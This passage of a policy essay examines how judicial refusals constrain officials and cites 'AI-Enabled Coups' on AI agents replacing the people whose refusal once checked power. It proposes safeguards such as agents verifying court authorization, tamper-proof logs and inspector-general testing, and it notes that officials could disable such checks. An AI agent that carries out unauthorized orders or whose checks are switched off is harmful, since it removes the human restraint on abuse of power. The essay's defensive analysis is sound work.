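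A judge's refusal works best when officials need somebody else's help to carry out an order. In Case A, the suspension continues only if the company keeps its model offline. If a judge refuses to ratify the order, the company can turn the model back on, and the law could protect it from penalties for doing so. An official who wanted to defy the judge would have to threaten the company or seize its computers, and the company could tell the public.

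In the other two cases, officials need no cooperation from the target. If they carry out a secret search that a judge has refused, they may be the only people who know. The judge has no investigators to discover it. Criminal penalties help only if a prosecutor learns of the offense and is willing to charge the government's own officials.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that leaders have always depended on many people to carry out their orders, and that those people could refuse. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, that restraint could disappear. The argument also applies to a judge's refusal, which has force partly because technicians, lawyers and agents hesitate to break the law. A few officials with a team of AI agents could search a company or attack a data center without asking any of them.

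Several measures would make defiance harder. The court could send its ruling directly to the staff who would carry out the action, as well as to the official who requested it. Congress could require the government's AI agents to check for a valid court authorization before starting a search, and to keep a record that officials can't alter. An official who controlled the agents might be able to disable that check, so an inspector general should test it regularly.

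Ratification plus notice offers further protection if officials must tell legislators by hour 24 how the judge ruled, because legislators will then know about a refusal and can ask whether the action stopped. Officials determined to defy the court might also lie to legislators, so the court should send its refusals to legislators directly.
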